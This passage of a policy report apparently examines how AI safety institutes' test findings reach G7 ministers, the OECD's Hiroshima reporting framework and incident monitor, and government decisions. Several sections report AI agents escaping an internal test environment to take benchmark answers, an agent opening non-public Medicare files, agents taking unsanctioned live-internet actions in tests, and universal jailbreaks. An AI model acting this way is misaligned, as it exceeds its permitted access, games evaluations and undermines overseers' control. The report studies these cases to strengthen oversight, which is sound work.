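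The ministers' offer was narrow. They invited "members of" the Network, so France could have kept the promise by inviting a few national officials, who need not have been testers. The offer did not give the Network a permanent role in the G7.

The subject was also narrower than the exchange of test results. A risk assessment framework is a procedure for deciding which dangers to look for, how to test for them and how serious a result is. Governments can compare their frameworks without sharing test scores. The comparison would still be useful because the Network's members have agreed on much of their testing method but not on thresholds. If two governments found they would respond differently to the same successful cyberattack test, they could discuss the difference before a real case arose.

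The ministers promised discussions but no report or common standard, and the only time limit was the end of the French presidency on 31 December 2026. They gave the OECD-run Reporting Framework a similar purpose, calling its newly revised version a key platform for bringing approaches to risk assessment closer together. However, the framework collects answers from companies, whereas the discussions could have drawn on the experience of government testers.

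Holding the discussions should not have been difficult, because the OECD and most of the Network's members were at the Paris meeting. The Japanese ministry's list of participants did not include the Network itself, but eight of its ten members attended as governments: its five G7 members, the EU, and Kenya and South Korea as invited countries. Australia and Singapore were absent.

The Paris text also shows how a technical body can get a paper in front of ministers. Inria, the French research institute for digital science and one of the bodies that make up France's institute, INESIA, led work on a policy paper about AI agents. The ministers "note" the French presidency's efforts on the paper, which in diplomatic language is weaker than "welcome" or "endorse". The mention is in a passage on energy and resources, so it is not evidence of ministers responding to a safety test.

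### What happened to the promise

Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI and digital technology, told the French Senate that she had held ministerial meetings in September and October to win support for a high-level group that would test advanced models and share information on risks and incidents. She said the United States was not ready to join the other six countries in a statement and had asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment. Her account appears in UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026), which relays a report by Politico Europe.

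After the online meeting on 20 October, France published a statement in its own name as chair. The ministers had also discussed the protection of young people, but the statement covered only AI security, according to 春夏冬's report for a Japanese news site, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (2026). The possible steps listed in the statement were closer coordination in identifying risks, the sharing of incident data and a separate high-level group.

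*G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety*, from the Japanese news agency Jiji Press, is more hopeful. It reports that the ministers "agreed" to strengthen cooperation and to consider common methods for assessing AI risks. They also discussed how to report and respond quickly to cyberattacks involving advanced AI. Both accounts could be true if every minister was willing to study these ideas but the United States would not sign a commitment. A chair's statement does not need every government's signature, so it is weak evidence of what governments other than the chair's will do.

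Common methods for assessing risk are close to what the ministers had promised in May to discuss with Network members and the OECD. But the accounts of the autumn meetings describe only ministers talking to each other, and there is no public record up to December 2026 of the promised discussions or any result. Specialists may have met without an announcement. If they did, they could have used the guidance on automated tests that the Network published in July.

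An anonymous White House official told Politico that the French plan was vague and that the administration worried about unnecessary bureaucracy. The official pointed instead to President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which brings together government and industry. The concern about bureaucracy has some merit for testing. Five of the G7 countries already belong to the Network, whose members have run joint tests, and another group might repeat their work.

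The objection is weaker against the plan to share information at a high level. The Network consists of technical bodies, and none of its published statements commits ministers to respond to a finding. Institutes could have sent urgent results to a standing group of senior officials, which would also have included Germany and Italy on equal terms. If France had proposed only that the group receive findings and incident reports, much of the American criticism would not have applied, though the United States might still have refused.

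The United States has accepted some joint language about the risks. The G7 foreign ministers issued a joint declaration after meeting in Paris on 9 and 10 November, within three weeks of the October meeting. The declaration covers the danger that malicious actors will use AI for cyberattacks and crime, and calls for stronger security in AI governance, according to Haberler's *G7 dışişleri bakanları Paris'te yapay zeka yönetişiminde güvenliğin altını çizdi* (2026). The seven governments still had no group to work on the problem at that point.

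### Through the cybersecurity agencies

Findings about cyberattacks reach the G7 more easily, because it already has groups for officials who deal with such attacks. One of them, the G7 Cyber Working Group, brings together national cybersecurity agencies, and the Paris ministers acknowledged that its output had informed their discussions on AI. In 2025 the group worked on the security of internet-connected devices such as routers and cameras, and in 2026 AI was one of its four subjects.

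In Britain, AISI gives its cyber results to the National Cyber Security Centre, whose officials can then raise them in the working group. The group's papers go to the digital ministers. Public statements document the first and last steps, but not whether the group's papers drew on a particular AISI test. France needs one step fewer because its national cybersecurity agency is part of INESIA.

This route suits urgent warnings. If a new model can break into weakly defended networks, cybersecurity agencies can tell each other and advise companies at home without waiting for ministers to negotiate a text. The route is much less useful for findings about biological weapons or an agent's tendency to exceed its instructions, because these agencies may lack the expertise or authority to respond.

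### What the leaders asked for in Evian

In their *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), dated 17 June, the G7 leaders meeting in Evian cited the rapid progress of frontier models. They asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI further with financial supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies, but did not mention the institutes.

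The leaders also asked the "G7 cyber expert group" to improve information sharing and identify good practice in light of recent developments in frontier models. This group is separate from the similarly named Cyber Working Group. It belongs to the G7's finance work and consists mainly of finance ministries, central banks and supervisors, so results discussed by the national cybersecurity agencies will not automatically reach it.

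The statement also encourages dialogue between cybersecurity agencies and "relevant institutions in existing G7 groups". A government could read "relevant institutions" to include its AI safety institute. But the wording creates no new group and gives no institute a right to attend, so each institute would depend on its own finance ministry or cybersecurity agency to bring it in.

The omission matters because finance officials need to know whether a model could attack a well-defended bank. AISI's published tests of Mythos Preview don't show this, but results from the defended ranges it plans to build would be directly relevant to the leaders' request. Without an institute involved, finance officials may have to rely on what companies tell them about their own models.

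The companies reached the leaders more directly. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended a working session on the last day of the summit, the first time such executives had joined the leaders in this way, according to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026). Executives from leading AI companies in every G7 country and India also attended. The session covered access to frontier models and threats to national security, which are also central to the institutes' work. The executives made their own proposal at the summit, and The Straits Times reported that the "trusted partners" scheme was also under discussion. An institute's result could still have come up if a leader's briefing had included it.

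AISI's findings could plausibly have had some influence on the growth statement, because in the ten weeks before it, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and AISI showed that the model could complete a long simulated attack. But Anthropic's own warnings and the American restrictions on its models, imposed five days before the statement, also explain why the leaders were concerned about frontier AI. The published texts don't show how much each of these contributed.

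### A quotation about children's safety

Bitter's article quotes wording from the G7 leaders' call for a safe digital space for minors, which they issued on the same day as the growth statement. He writes that the leaders unanimously agreed to the sharing of data, "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. Taken alone, that sentence would make Evian look like a breakthrough for the institutes, but the growth statement does not contain the wording.

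Bitter's quotation leaves out the end of the original sentence, which gives the purpose as "to objectively evaluate impact on minors’ safety". The leaders wrote that science and policymaking benefit from impartial evaluations and common standards, and they promised to work with others to support research and evaluations in this field. They did not commit themselves to common standards for testing frontier models.

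An institute that wants to test chatbots for risks to children could reasonably cite the call. The Network's exercise on safeguards in ten languages would be a good starting point for these tests. The call doesn't provide the same support for testing for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

The call also has a deadline, unlike the leaders' requests on frontier models. The leaders asked their ministers to meet regularly and assess progress on protecting minors by the end of 2026, and the subject was on the agenda of the October meeting. A similar deadline for the discussions promised in Paris would have made it easier to check whether France had held them.

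### Through the OECD's experts

The OECD has expert groups on subjects such as AI incidents and AI risk. Institute specialists can comment on drafts in these groups, alongside people from companies, universities and civil society.

Suppose an AISI specialist thinks a draft definition of an AI incident would miss cases where an agent escapes from a test environment but does no damage. The specialist can propose different wording and explain it with examples. The OECD secretariat then revises the draft and sends it to national delegates, who may still remove points their governments dislike. The specialist has the most influence before governments have taken positions.

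Improving an OECD definition takes time, but it can allow an institute to affect laws in countries it has never advised. For example, the OECD revised its definition of an AI system in 2023, and the EU used very similar wording in its AI Act.

Outsiders can rarely measure this influence. OECD reports usually credit an expert group as a whole, without recording which member suggested which change. Institute specialists can probably improve these texts, but readers can seldom confirm from the finished report that they did.

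Findings can also reach the G7 through the OECD. It was a "knowledge partner" at the Montréal meeting and helped the ministers in Paris in the same role. For the French presidency, it wrote a discussion paper on the benefits of AI openness, which the ministers cited when they adopted common terms for describing how open a model is. A specialist who contributes to such a paper can reach the ministers without persuading seven governments one by one. This route worked for the openness paper but has not yet been shown to work for an institute's test results.

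The OECD can publish short articles on its AI policy website faster than longer publications because member governments do not have to negotiate the articles' wording. An article can bring a new result to officials in many countries within weeks, but it does not commit any government to anything. Two of these articles cover subjects that the institutes work on. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* links better evaluation to trust, security and the adoption of AI, and *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* discusses the recent incidents in which AI agents escaped from their testing environments.

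### Through the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* reviews the scientific evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Governments asked for it at the Bletchley summit in 2023, and independent experts write it under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. An advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations comments on the drafts, but the experts decide what to write.

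Institutes get their findings into the report mainly by publishing them. If a published result includes enough detail about the method, the report can compare it with company tests and academic studies and judge how strong the evidence is. Officials then see the finding in its scientific context, alongside conflicting results. Confidential results can't enter the review this way, which is another reason to publish at least a summary.

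The report is especially useful to governments without strong institutes. All seven G7 countries, China and the OECD nominated people to the panel for the first edition, so German and Italian officials could comment on a summary of the evidence even though their countries didn't belong to the Network. China's participation gave the report a wider reach than any of the G7's groups.

The British institute provides the report's secretariat and is a source of its evidence. This dual role helps British results reach the writers. It could also make other governments suspect that the review favours British work, which is why the experts' control over the content matters.

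The report's weakness is that it lags behind events. The 2026 edition came out two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it could not include the tests that worried governments in the spring. The writers have published shorter updates between editions to reduce this delay. The report also makes no policy recommendations, so a minister can learn from it what the evidence supports and where experts disagree, but must get proposals for a decision from someone else.

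### From a French to an American presidency

The United States takes over the G7 presidency on 1 January 2027. The Paris ministers tied the promised discussions to "France's G7 presidency", so their promise does not bind the next presidency. Le Hénanff planned to raise her proposal for a high-level group again in December 2026, only weeks before the handover, which left her little time to persuade the country that had refused it.

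The G7's priorities have shifted quickly with earlier changes of presidency. Canada's ministers concentrated on AI adoption, while France's put secure AI first. The leaders' priorities also shift. Bitter found that the share of digital commitments in their declarations rose to 47% in 2025 and then fell at Evian, largely because geopolitical crises and economic problems took up more of the texts. An institute that spends a year preparing evidence for one presidency may find that the next has little interest in it.

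Work lasts longer when someone other than the chair keeps it going. The OECD runs the questionnaire for the Hiroshima code of conduct, and Japan, Italy, Canada and France all supported the wider process in turn. The G7 groups on semiconductors and quantum technologies also continued from Canada's presidency into France's. By contrast, the ministers' text from Paris no longer mentioned the G7 AI Network that Canada had launched, within six months of its earlier inclusion, though the network's members may have kept working together.

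The United States can already narrow a G7 text when another country is chair. AI's energy use was one of the main points of disagreement in Paris, and the ministers ended up mentioning its energy impact only in terms of consumption, according to CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026). The United States is unlikely to prioritize a proposal as chair that it refused as a participant.

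Some G7 work on evaluation could continue under the American presidency. The US government might support common measurement, especially if it built on NIST's draft and helped American companies sell abroad. It is less likely to support a group that could give other governments grounds to restrict American models.

The OECD, the cybersecurity agencies and the Network can continue their technical work under any presidency. But the United States also belongs to all three groups, and the OECD Council normally decides by consensus. Moving a proposal from the G7 to the OECD would give it permanent staff and more time but would not remove the American objection.

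Le Hénanff has said that France will also pursue the subject in Europe, with the help of INESIA and Inria. A European group could include Germany and Italy and work closely with the EU's AI Office, but it would need a separate arrangement with Britain to draw on AISI's tests.

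## What do the OECD's reporting schemes collect, and could institutes check it?

The OECD runs two schemes on AI risk that continue whichever country chairs the G7. In the Hiroshima Reporting Framework, organisations write their own reports on how they manage the risks of their AI. The OECD also records AI incidents and near misses, mostly from the news. Neither scheme therefore depends on government tests. An institute could check some of this material, but checking much of it would require access to company records.

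### The code and its questionnaire

The Hiroshima code of conduct, which the G7 adopted in 2023, asks developers of advanced AI to take 11 actions. In short, they should:

1. identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life;
2. find and fix weaknesses, incidents and patterns of misuse after release;
3. publish what their systems can and can't do, and which uses are suitable;
4. share information and report incidents;
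5. adopt and disclose policies for managing risk;
6. invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders;
7. help people recognise AI-generated content, for example through watermarks;
8. give priority to research on safety and on risks to society;
9. give priority to AI that addresses major world problems;
10. support international technical standards;
11. control the data they use and protect personal data and intellectual property.

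The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, the questionnaire for the first round in 2025, turns these actions into 39 questions.

| Section of the questionnaire | Actions covered | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 1, 4, 6, 10 | 8 |
| Risk management and information security | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | 8 |
| Transparency reporting | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 5 |
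| Governance and incident management | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 8 |
| Content authentication | 7, 10 | 2 |
| Research and investment in safety | 1, 7, 8 | 4 |
| Human and global interests | 9 | 4 |

Action 4, on sharing information and reporting incidents, comes up in four of the seven sections. But most of the questions are about methods and policies. A company has to explain how it tests its models and whether it publishes the results, but it isn't asked for test scores, the number of incidents or how long it took to report an incident.

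Participation is voluntary. As Bogen, Kerry and colleagues explain in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), to take part an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on AI. China meets none of these conditions, so its developers are not eligible.

The OECD publishes each report in full under the name of the organisation that submitted it. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the secretariat checks that the organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links. It does not check whether the answers are true; the organisation vouches for their accuracy. A place on the OECD's list therefore does not mean that the OECD endorses a company's practices or certifies that the company follows the code.

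The OECD may remove an organisation that has not reported for more than a year, has given inaccurate information or has acted inconsistently with its own report. The rules do not name anyone to investigate such cases. Because the secretariat does not examine the substance of reports, it is unlikely to discover a false answer by itself.

### From 19 reports to 60

In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor the code. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a draft questionnaire between 9 July and 6 September, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD launched the final version on 7 February 2025, by which time 13 large companies had pledged to report, according to its *How the G7’s new AI reporting framework could shape the future*.

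The first 19 reports came out in April 2025. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists 12 of the 13 companies that had pledged, along with seven other organisations, including a Korean preparatory school. Amazon, the thirteenth company, reported in October.

The OECD published its analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks*, in September 2025. It covers 20 organisations. The OECD's website now puts the number at 25, which is how many reports had come out by the end of that year. Among the findings in the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* are that:

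- developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards;
- larger technology firms paid more attention to risks to society as a whole and had more advanced methods of evaluation;
- most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but few used watermarks or similar tools;
- several participants found that writing the report improved coordination between their technical, legal and executive teams.

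These findings describe what the organisations reported, which may differ from what they did. The reports are also hard to compare. Bogen and colleagues found that the first 24 ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen covered company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Companies described their tests but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results, and most did not clearly separate practices already in use from planned ones. An official could not use these reports to decide which of two developers tests more thoroughly for cyber risks.

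Participants strongly opposed any ranking of the reports, because it could penalise honesty and deter others from joining. The concern is reasonable in a voluntary scheme, since a company that admits to a weakness could rank below one that leaves it out, and a company that doesn't report at all wouldn't be ranked. But without any check on the answers, an honest company gets no more credit than one that exaggerates.

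The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework in Paris on 28 May 2026. According to the OECD (2026), the new version distinguishes between model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use), so that each can focus on the questions relevant to it. It also takes account of AI agents and lets organisations refer to tools in an OECD catalogue. The OECD simplified the form mainly to attract smaller firms, and more than 50 organisations pledged to complete it.

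By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports from 44 organisations, 35 of them in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both years. Meta and xAI had never reported. Amazon and the French developer Mistral had both pledged to use version 2.0, but Mistral had not yet published a report and Amazon's only report was from October 2025. Eight other organisations from the first round had also gone more than a year without a new report and could lose their listing under the rules.

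Most of the companies that joined the framework in 2026 are ones the institutes have little reason to test. Of the 19 newcomers, Cohere is the only prominent developer of large general-purpose models. Others include the Paris transport operator RATP and the recruitment platform Malt. These companies' reports may help their customers, but an institute checking reports on frontier models would need to look at only a handful of the 44 organisations.

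### Checking one company's answers

Some answers give an institute almost nothing to check. In Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), most answers only refer the reader to a section of the company's Transparency Hub, a set of web pages that Anthropic can change without changing the report. The current hub page, *Voluntary Commitments*, mentions SB 53, a Californian law that was still a bill when the company reported in April 2025. So a reader who follows the link today can't be sure what Anthropic was claiming then. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies answer in the report, even if they have to copy text from elsewhere.

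OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is a more useful example because it answers the questions directly. Asked how it assesses risk, the company described its Preparedness Framework, under which it rates models by how dangerous their capabilities are. A model rated "High" needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and one rated "Critical" needs them before OpenAI develops it further. The company also described its pre-release tests and its work with outside testers.

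The table shows what an institute could learn about these claims by testing a model and what it would need to see inside the company.

| OpenAI's claim | What an institute's test could show | What internal records could show | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| It evaluates models for chemical, biological, cyber and autonomy risks | Whether a model has a dangerous ability that the company missed | When the company ran its tests, and with how much effort | Which abilities are dangerous enough to test for |
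| Models with a "High" rating get sufficient safeguards before release | Whether attackers can break the safeguards | When the company added the safeguards, and who approved the release | How much remaining risk is acceptable |
| More than 100 outside testers tried GPT-4o before release | Nothing | Who took part, which versions they tested and what they found | Whether the group was varied enough |
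| Sensitive tests take place in secure environments | Whether a model can escape from a copy of the environment | Access lists, logs and past breaches | Which tests are sensitive enough to need such protection |

An institute is best able to check the claims about capabilities and safeguards. For example, it could run its own tests on a model that OpenAI had rated below "High" for cyber risk. If the model completed attacks that fit the company's description of "High", that would be strong evidence that the rating was wrong. Similarly, a successful jailbreak would be strong evidence against the company's claims about its safeguards. If the institute's tests produced no such attacks or jailbreaks, that would be much weaker evidence that the claims were right.

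OpenAI has given outside testers enough access for checks of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that the company listed the American and British institutes among those that tested GPT-5 before release. At least one outside evaluator could test without the usual filters, and at least one used a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI had not trained to refuse dangerous requests. No evaluator had continuous access for more than two to three weeks, which is long enough to test a claim about what a model can do but too short to examine how a company manages risk over a year.

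Institutes would need documents to check other claims. Testing GPT-4o can't show whether 100 people tried it before release or whether OpenAI changed anything in response. The company may also have reorganised since it wrote the report. In August 2026 the OECD's incident monitor recorded news that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team and given its duties to other groups. An inspector would want to know who now rates the models and whether those people can still delay a release. OpenAI published a new Hiroshima report in October, about 17 months after the first.

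External reviewers can use a company's internal material to check its safety claims, as METR did with Anthropic. Anthropic argued in a risk report that the danger of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on non-public material from the company and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR had significant objections to the rigour of the argument, which a new capability test would not have settled. An institute could do similar reviews, but it would need access to documents as well as models, and staff who know how to audit an organisation.

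The claim about secure environments shows how an answer can be accurate but incomplete. OpenAI listed restricted staff access, logs and monitoring, which mainly protect an unreleased model from people. In July 2026, agents got out of an internal test environment and took benchmark answers from Hugging Face. OpenAI may have had every protection it listed and still lacked an effective way to keep agents inside the environment. An institute could have looked for this gap by placing a capable agent in a copy of the environment and telling it to get out.

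Testing cannot determine what counts as "sufficient" or "acceptable". OpenAI compares the likelihood and impact of each risk with its own thresholds, and it noted that what is acceptable in one product may be high-risk in another. An institute can estimate how often an attack succeeds, but only a government can decide whether the public should bear that risk.

### How a formal link could work

The Hiroshima reports are not formally linked to institutes' tests. The questionnaire asks whether a company uses independent outside experts, and OpenAI mentioned the American and British institutes in its answer on testing. OpenAI did not have to state which models the institutes had tested or what they had found, and the OECD did not ask the institutes to confirm the answer. The institutes could have confirmed it from their own files without running new tests.

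The G7 ministers praised the revised framework in Paris in May 2026, but the discussions they promised with the OECD and the Network's members have produced no public result. According to *From black box AI to operational AI transparency*, an article on the OECD's website, the framework could set the standard for credible transparency. It would be more likely to do so if institutes confirmed at least some of the answers.

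The OECD could start with an optional entry for outside tests. A company would name the institute, the exact model version, the dates and the kind of test, and the institute would confirm or correct these facts. The entry could link to any findings the institute had published. Confirming these facts wouldn't reveal trade secrets or dangerous details, and it wouldn't rank anyone. Officials would at least know which claims about outside testing they could rely on.

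A stronger version would let institutes dispute a company's answers. If an institute found that a company's safeguards did not match its report, the institute could tell the OECD, which could ask for an explanation or remove the company from the list. The rules already allow removal for inaccurate reports, so the OECD would mainly need a procedure for receiving evidence.

But companies could respond by writing vaguer answers, or stop reporting altogether. An institute also depends on these companies for access and might not want to accuse them in public. The OECD would therefore do better to begin with confirmed facts and add disputes later, if at all. Neither version would address vague answers, so the OECD would also have to ask more specific questions.

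### Incidents, hazards and the news

The OECD's incident work starts from events instead of policies. In definitions published in 2024, the OECD describes an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm can be:

- injury or damage to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
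- a violation of human rights, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not done so. This category is important for the institutes because a test that reveals dangerous behaviour usually ends before anyone gets hurt. If the OECD counted only actual harm, it would exclude most of what the institutes find.

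The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) searches news articles for AI-related incidents and hazards, then uses AI to sort and summarise them. It can cover many countries without waiting for companies or governments to report anything. But it misses whatever journalists don't cover, and if newspapers write more about AI agents, it can record more incidents even if agents cause no more harm.

Another weakness is that the monitor includes events other than actions by AI systems, such as OpenAI's reorganisation. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) has a summary marked as AI-generated and a warning that the information does not represent the OECD's official views. One reason the monitor gives for including the event is that the article mentions models that could help people make biological weapons. Losing a safety team may well increase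 risk, but it is a management decision, so an official who wants to count dangerous actions by AI systems should leave it out. The monitor works well as an early list of stories to look into, but much less well as a set of statistics.

In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework that could produce better records. It has 29 criteria in eight groups, ranging from the date of the event to the kind of model involved. Only a few are mandatory, so someone can file a basic report before knowing all the facts. Governments can build the criteria into their own reporting systems, but the framework does not oblige companies to report and sets no deadline.

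### The Medicare case as an incident report

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The table lists these facts under the framework's eight groups and shows who could supply the missing information.

| Group of criteria | Medicare case | Who could complete it |
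|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the incident | An OpenAI agent opened non-public files in June 2026, in Australia | OpenAI: exact time, product and version |
| Harm | Unauthorised access; severity depends on the files and on what happened to their contents | OpenAI and the Australian government |
| People and planet | Possible effect on privacy | The Australian government: whose data, if anyone's |
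| Economic context | Health and public administration | The Australian government: effect on the service |
| Data and input | Files from the portal | OpenAI: what the agent read and kept |
| AI model | The model behind the agent | OpenAI; an institute could test the same version |
| Task and output | The agent went beyond public files | OpenAI: its instructions, tools and supervision; an institute could try to reproduce the action |
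| Other information | OpenAI informed the government on 10 September | OpenAI: what it changed; an institute could test the change |

The contents of the files determine whether the case is an incident or a hazard. If the files held personal information and the access broke privacy law, the event meets the OECD's definition of an incident even if nobody misused the data. If they held only harmless technical documents, "hazard" may be the better label, because the same behaviour could plausibly expose personal information next time. The agency that owns the files has to check what they held, because an institute can't find that out by testing the model.

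OpenAI learned of the access one to three months after it happened, then took 10 to 40 days to inform the government, depending on when in August it found out. Altogether, 72 to 101 days passed. A reporting deadline can shorten only the second of these delays. To shorten the first, the company would have to monitor its agents better, and an institute could help by testing whether the monitoring catches an agent that opens files it shouldn't.

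The Australian government could not have predicted either delay from OpenAI's 2025 Hiroshima report. The company wrote that it shares information about incidents "when appropriate", through direct communication, public posts and any disclosures the law requires. It gave no time limit, so waiting either 10 days or 40 would be consistent with its answer. If the questionnaire included a question about how soon companies notify an affected government, later incidents would show whether they kept to their answers.

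The news-based monitor could not have shortened the delays either, because journalists can't report an event that neither the company nor the victim has noticed. Between June and August, the best evidence was probably in OpenAI's own logs.

### What institutes could add, and how quickly

In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 122 of its own test runs, 10 of which included unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Under the OECD's definitions, failed actions that harmed nobody would count as hazards. The institute has the logs, so it could enter each hazard in the common framework with the model version, the task and the steps the agent took.

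The other 112 runs are just as valuable, because news reports and incident databases record the cases in which something went wrong but not how often an agent did the same kind of job without trouble. With both numbers, an institute can estimate a rate, in this case 10 out of 122, or about 8%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 5% to 14%. This estimate applies only to similar tests, not to how often OpenAI's or Anthropic's customers see such behaviour, because a cyber test gives an agent unusual tasks and tools. Runs of the same task on the same model may also be too alike to count as independent evidence.

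After a case like the one at Medicare, an institute could build a copy of the portal, give the same agent the same job and count how often it opened the closed files. The rarer the behaviour, the more runs the institute would need. If the agent opens such files with probability p in each independent run, the chance of seeing this at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the institute would need 36 runs if the rate were 8%, about 300 if it were 1%, and about 3,000 if it were 0.1%.

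Failing to reproduce the action in 50 runs would therefore not show that the first event was a fluke. If the action occurs once in a thousand jobs, a company whose agents complete 100,000 jobs a day (an invented figure) would still see it 100 times a day. For rare behaviour, searching the developer's logs for similar cases is likely to be quicker than running new tests. The institute could advise the company on what to look for, or check a sample of the results.

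The developer should report the basic facts without waiting for any of this. It can give the time, the product and the affected website within days, and the affected government can begin to examine its files. An institute could probably deliver a first technical note two to four weeks after it receives the model version and the logs. That pace is realistic for a well-staffed team with access, since Britain's institute published its first results for Claude Mythos Preview in the month Anthropic announced the model. Estimates of rare events and tests of the repair would take longer, and the institute could add them to the report as they are completed.

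If OpenAI had reported the Medicare case as soon as it learned of it in early August, for example, a government could have had a first technical note before 10 September. Australia's institute would be the natural author, but its testing capacity is new, and it might need help from Britain. A partner would need the logs, which may contain private data from the files, so the developer and the government would first have to agree on what to remove.

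The other members of the Network would need only a short notice about what the agent did and how to look for the same behaviour in their own countries. An institute could send this within days, and the OECD could publish a similar summary once the affected website was secure.

Institutes should run such tests on a closed copy of the website, because trying to reproduce an incident on the live site could cause another one. The 10 British runs show that an agent under test can act on the live internet without permission.

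## Have institutes' findings changed what governments do?

Governments have acted on some of the institutes' findings, but more often the public evidence shows only that a decision came after a test. The British cyber advice of April 2026 is explicitly based on a test result. OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request until the American centre had tested it, but the government has not published what the testers found. The EU's AI Office has the legal power to act against a developer, but its first questions about escaped AI agents followed company disclosures and press reports, and by December 2026 it had announced no enforcement decision.

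### When is a finding actionable?

To be actionable, a finding must bear on a specific decision, reach someone with the power to make it before they decide, and provide evidence strong enough to change their choice. A finding that fails to do any one of these can still be good science, but it is unlikely to change what a government does.

*What should evaluators prioritise when resources are limited?*, a 2026 paper from the French institute, INESIA, deals with shortages of time, computing power, access and expertise. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, evaluators should start by identifying the decision their work is meant to inform and who will make it, then ask which findings could change the outcome. If no possible result would change the decision, the institute should work on something else.

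An institute also has to find out when the decision will be made. A developer may plan to release a model in three weeks, and G7 officials may finish a text well before the ministers meet. Rough results available before the decision are more useful than thorough ones that come too late, so INESIA's advice to begin with light tests helps.

The same idea appears in *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for how evaluators should report their work. Evaluators following its checklist would state which decisions their results inform and which outcomes would trigger specific actions, such as stopping a release, redesigning a product or monitoring it more closely. They would also state who should use the results and for what purposes nobody should use them. A minister who receives such a report can see whether the testers had the minister's decision in mind.

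How strong the evidence must be depends on what the official already believes. In an invented example, an official can delay a model's release if its safeguards are too weak. She thinks there is a 20% chance that they are, and she would delay the release if the chance were above 50%. Bayes' rule shows how a test result should change her view:

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(result if safeguards are weak) / P(result if safeguards are adequate)

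A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4, so to raise that chance above 50%, the result must be more than four times as likely with weak safeguards as with adequate ones. Suppose the testers can find a jailbreak in every weak system, but also in half of the adequate ones. Finding one then only doubles the odds, to 1 to 2, or a 33% chance, and the official lets the release go ahead. Now suppose they look only for jailbreaks that take less than an hour to find, and succeed with 80% of weak systems and 10% of adequate ones. A success multiplies the odds by eight, to 2 to 1, or a 67% chance, and she delays the release.

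By December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, so finding one in a model is little evidence that the model is worse protected than its rivals. The time an expert needs to find one is much better evidence for deciding whether to release the model. A developer deciding whether to repair the weakness, however, needs only a working jailbreak as evidence.

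### Which decisions followed from a test?

The best public evidence that a finding influenced a government is a statement by the decision-maker that cites it. Even that isn't conclusive, because officials can cite a test to support a choice they have already made. A report that a government waited for a test before deciding is weaker evidence. If a decision merely came after a test, the test may have had nothing to do with it. A finding may also have influenced a decision without any public mention, since institutes brief ministers in private.

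| Finding | Recipient | Decision | Dates | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI found dozens of weaknesses in pre-release tests | Developers | Whether to repair them | Annual report for 2025–26 | Plausible; the total counts weaknesses, not repairs |
| AISI showed that Claude Mythos Preview could complete a long simulated attack | British organisations | Advice on updates, access and logs | Both April 2026 | Cited: AISI based the advice on the result |
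| The same | Other governments | Whether to work with AISI | Test and interest both April 2026 | A British minister linked the two |
| The same | G7 leaders | Tasks for finance and cyber officials | Test April, tasks 17 June 2026 | Came later; the leaders did not cite the test |
| The US centre judged the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 to be strong | US Commerce Department | Lifting of export restrictions | 12 to 30 June 2026 | Partial: the Commerce Secretary cited analysis of the model, but also promises by the company |
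| The US centre tested GPT-5.6; results unpublished | US Commerce Department | Clearance for wide release | Preview 26 June, clearance by 8 July 2026 | Press reports say that clearance followed the tests |
| Companies and the press reported that agents had escaped from tests | EU AI Office | Requests for information | Incidents disclosed from July, questions in autumn 2026 | Cited, but the information did not come from the Office's own tests |

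### Repairs before release

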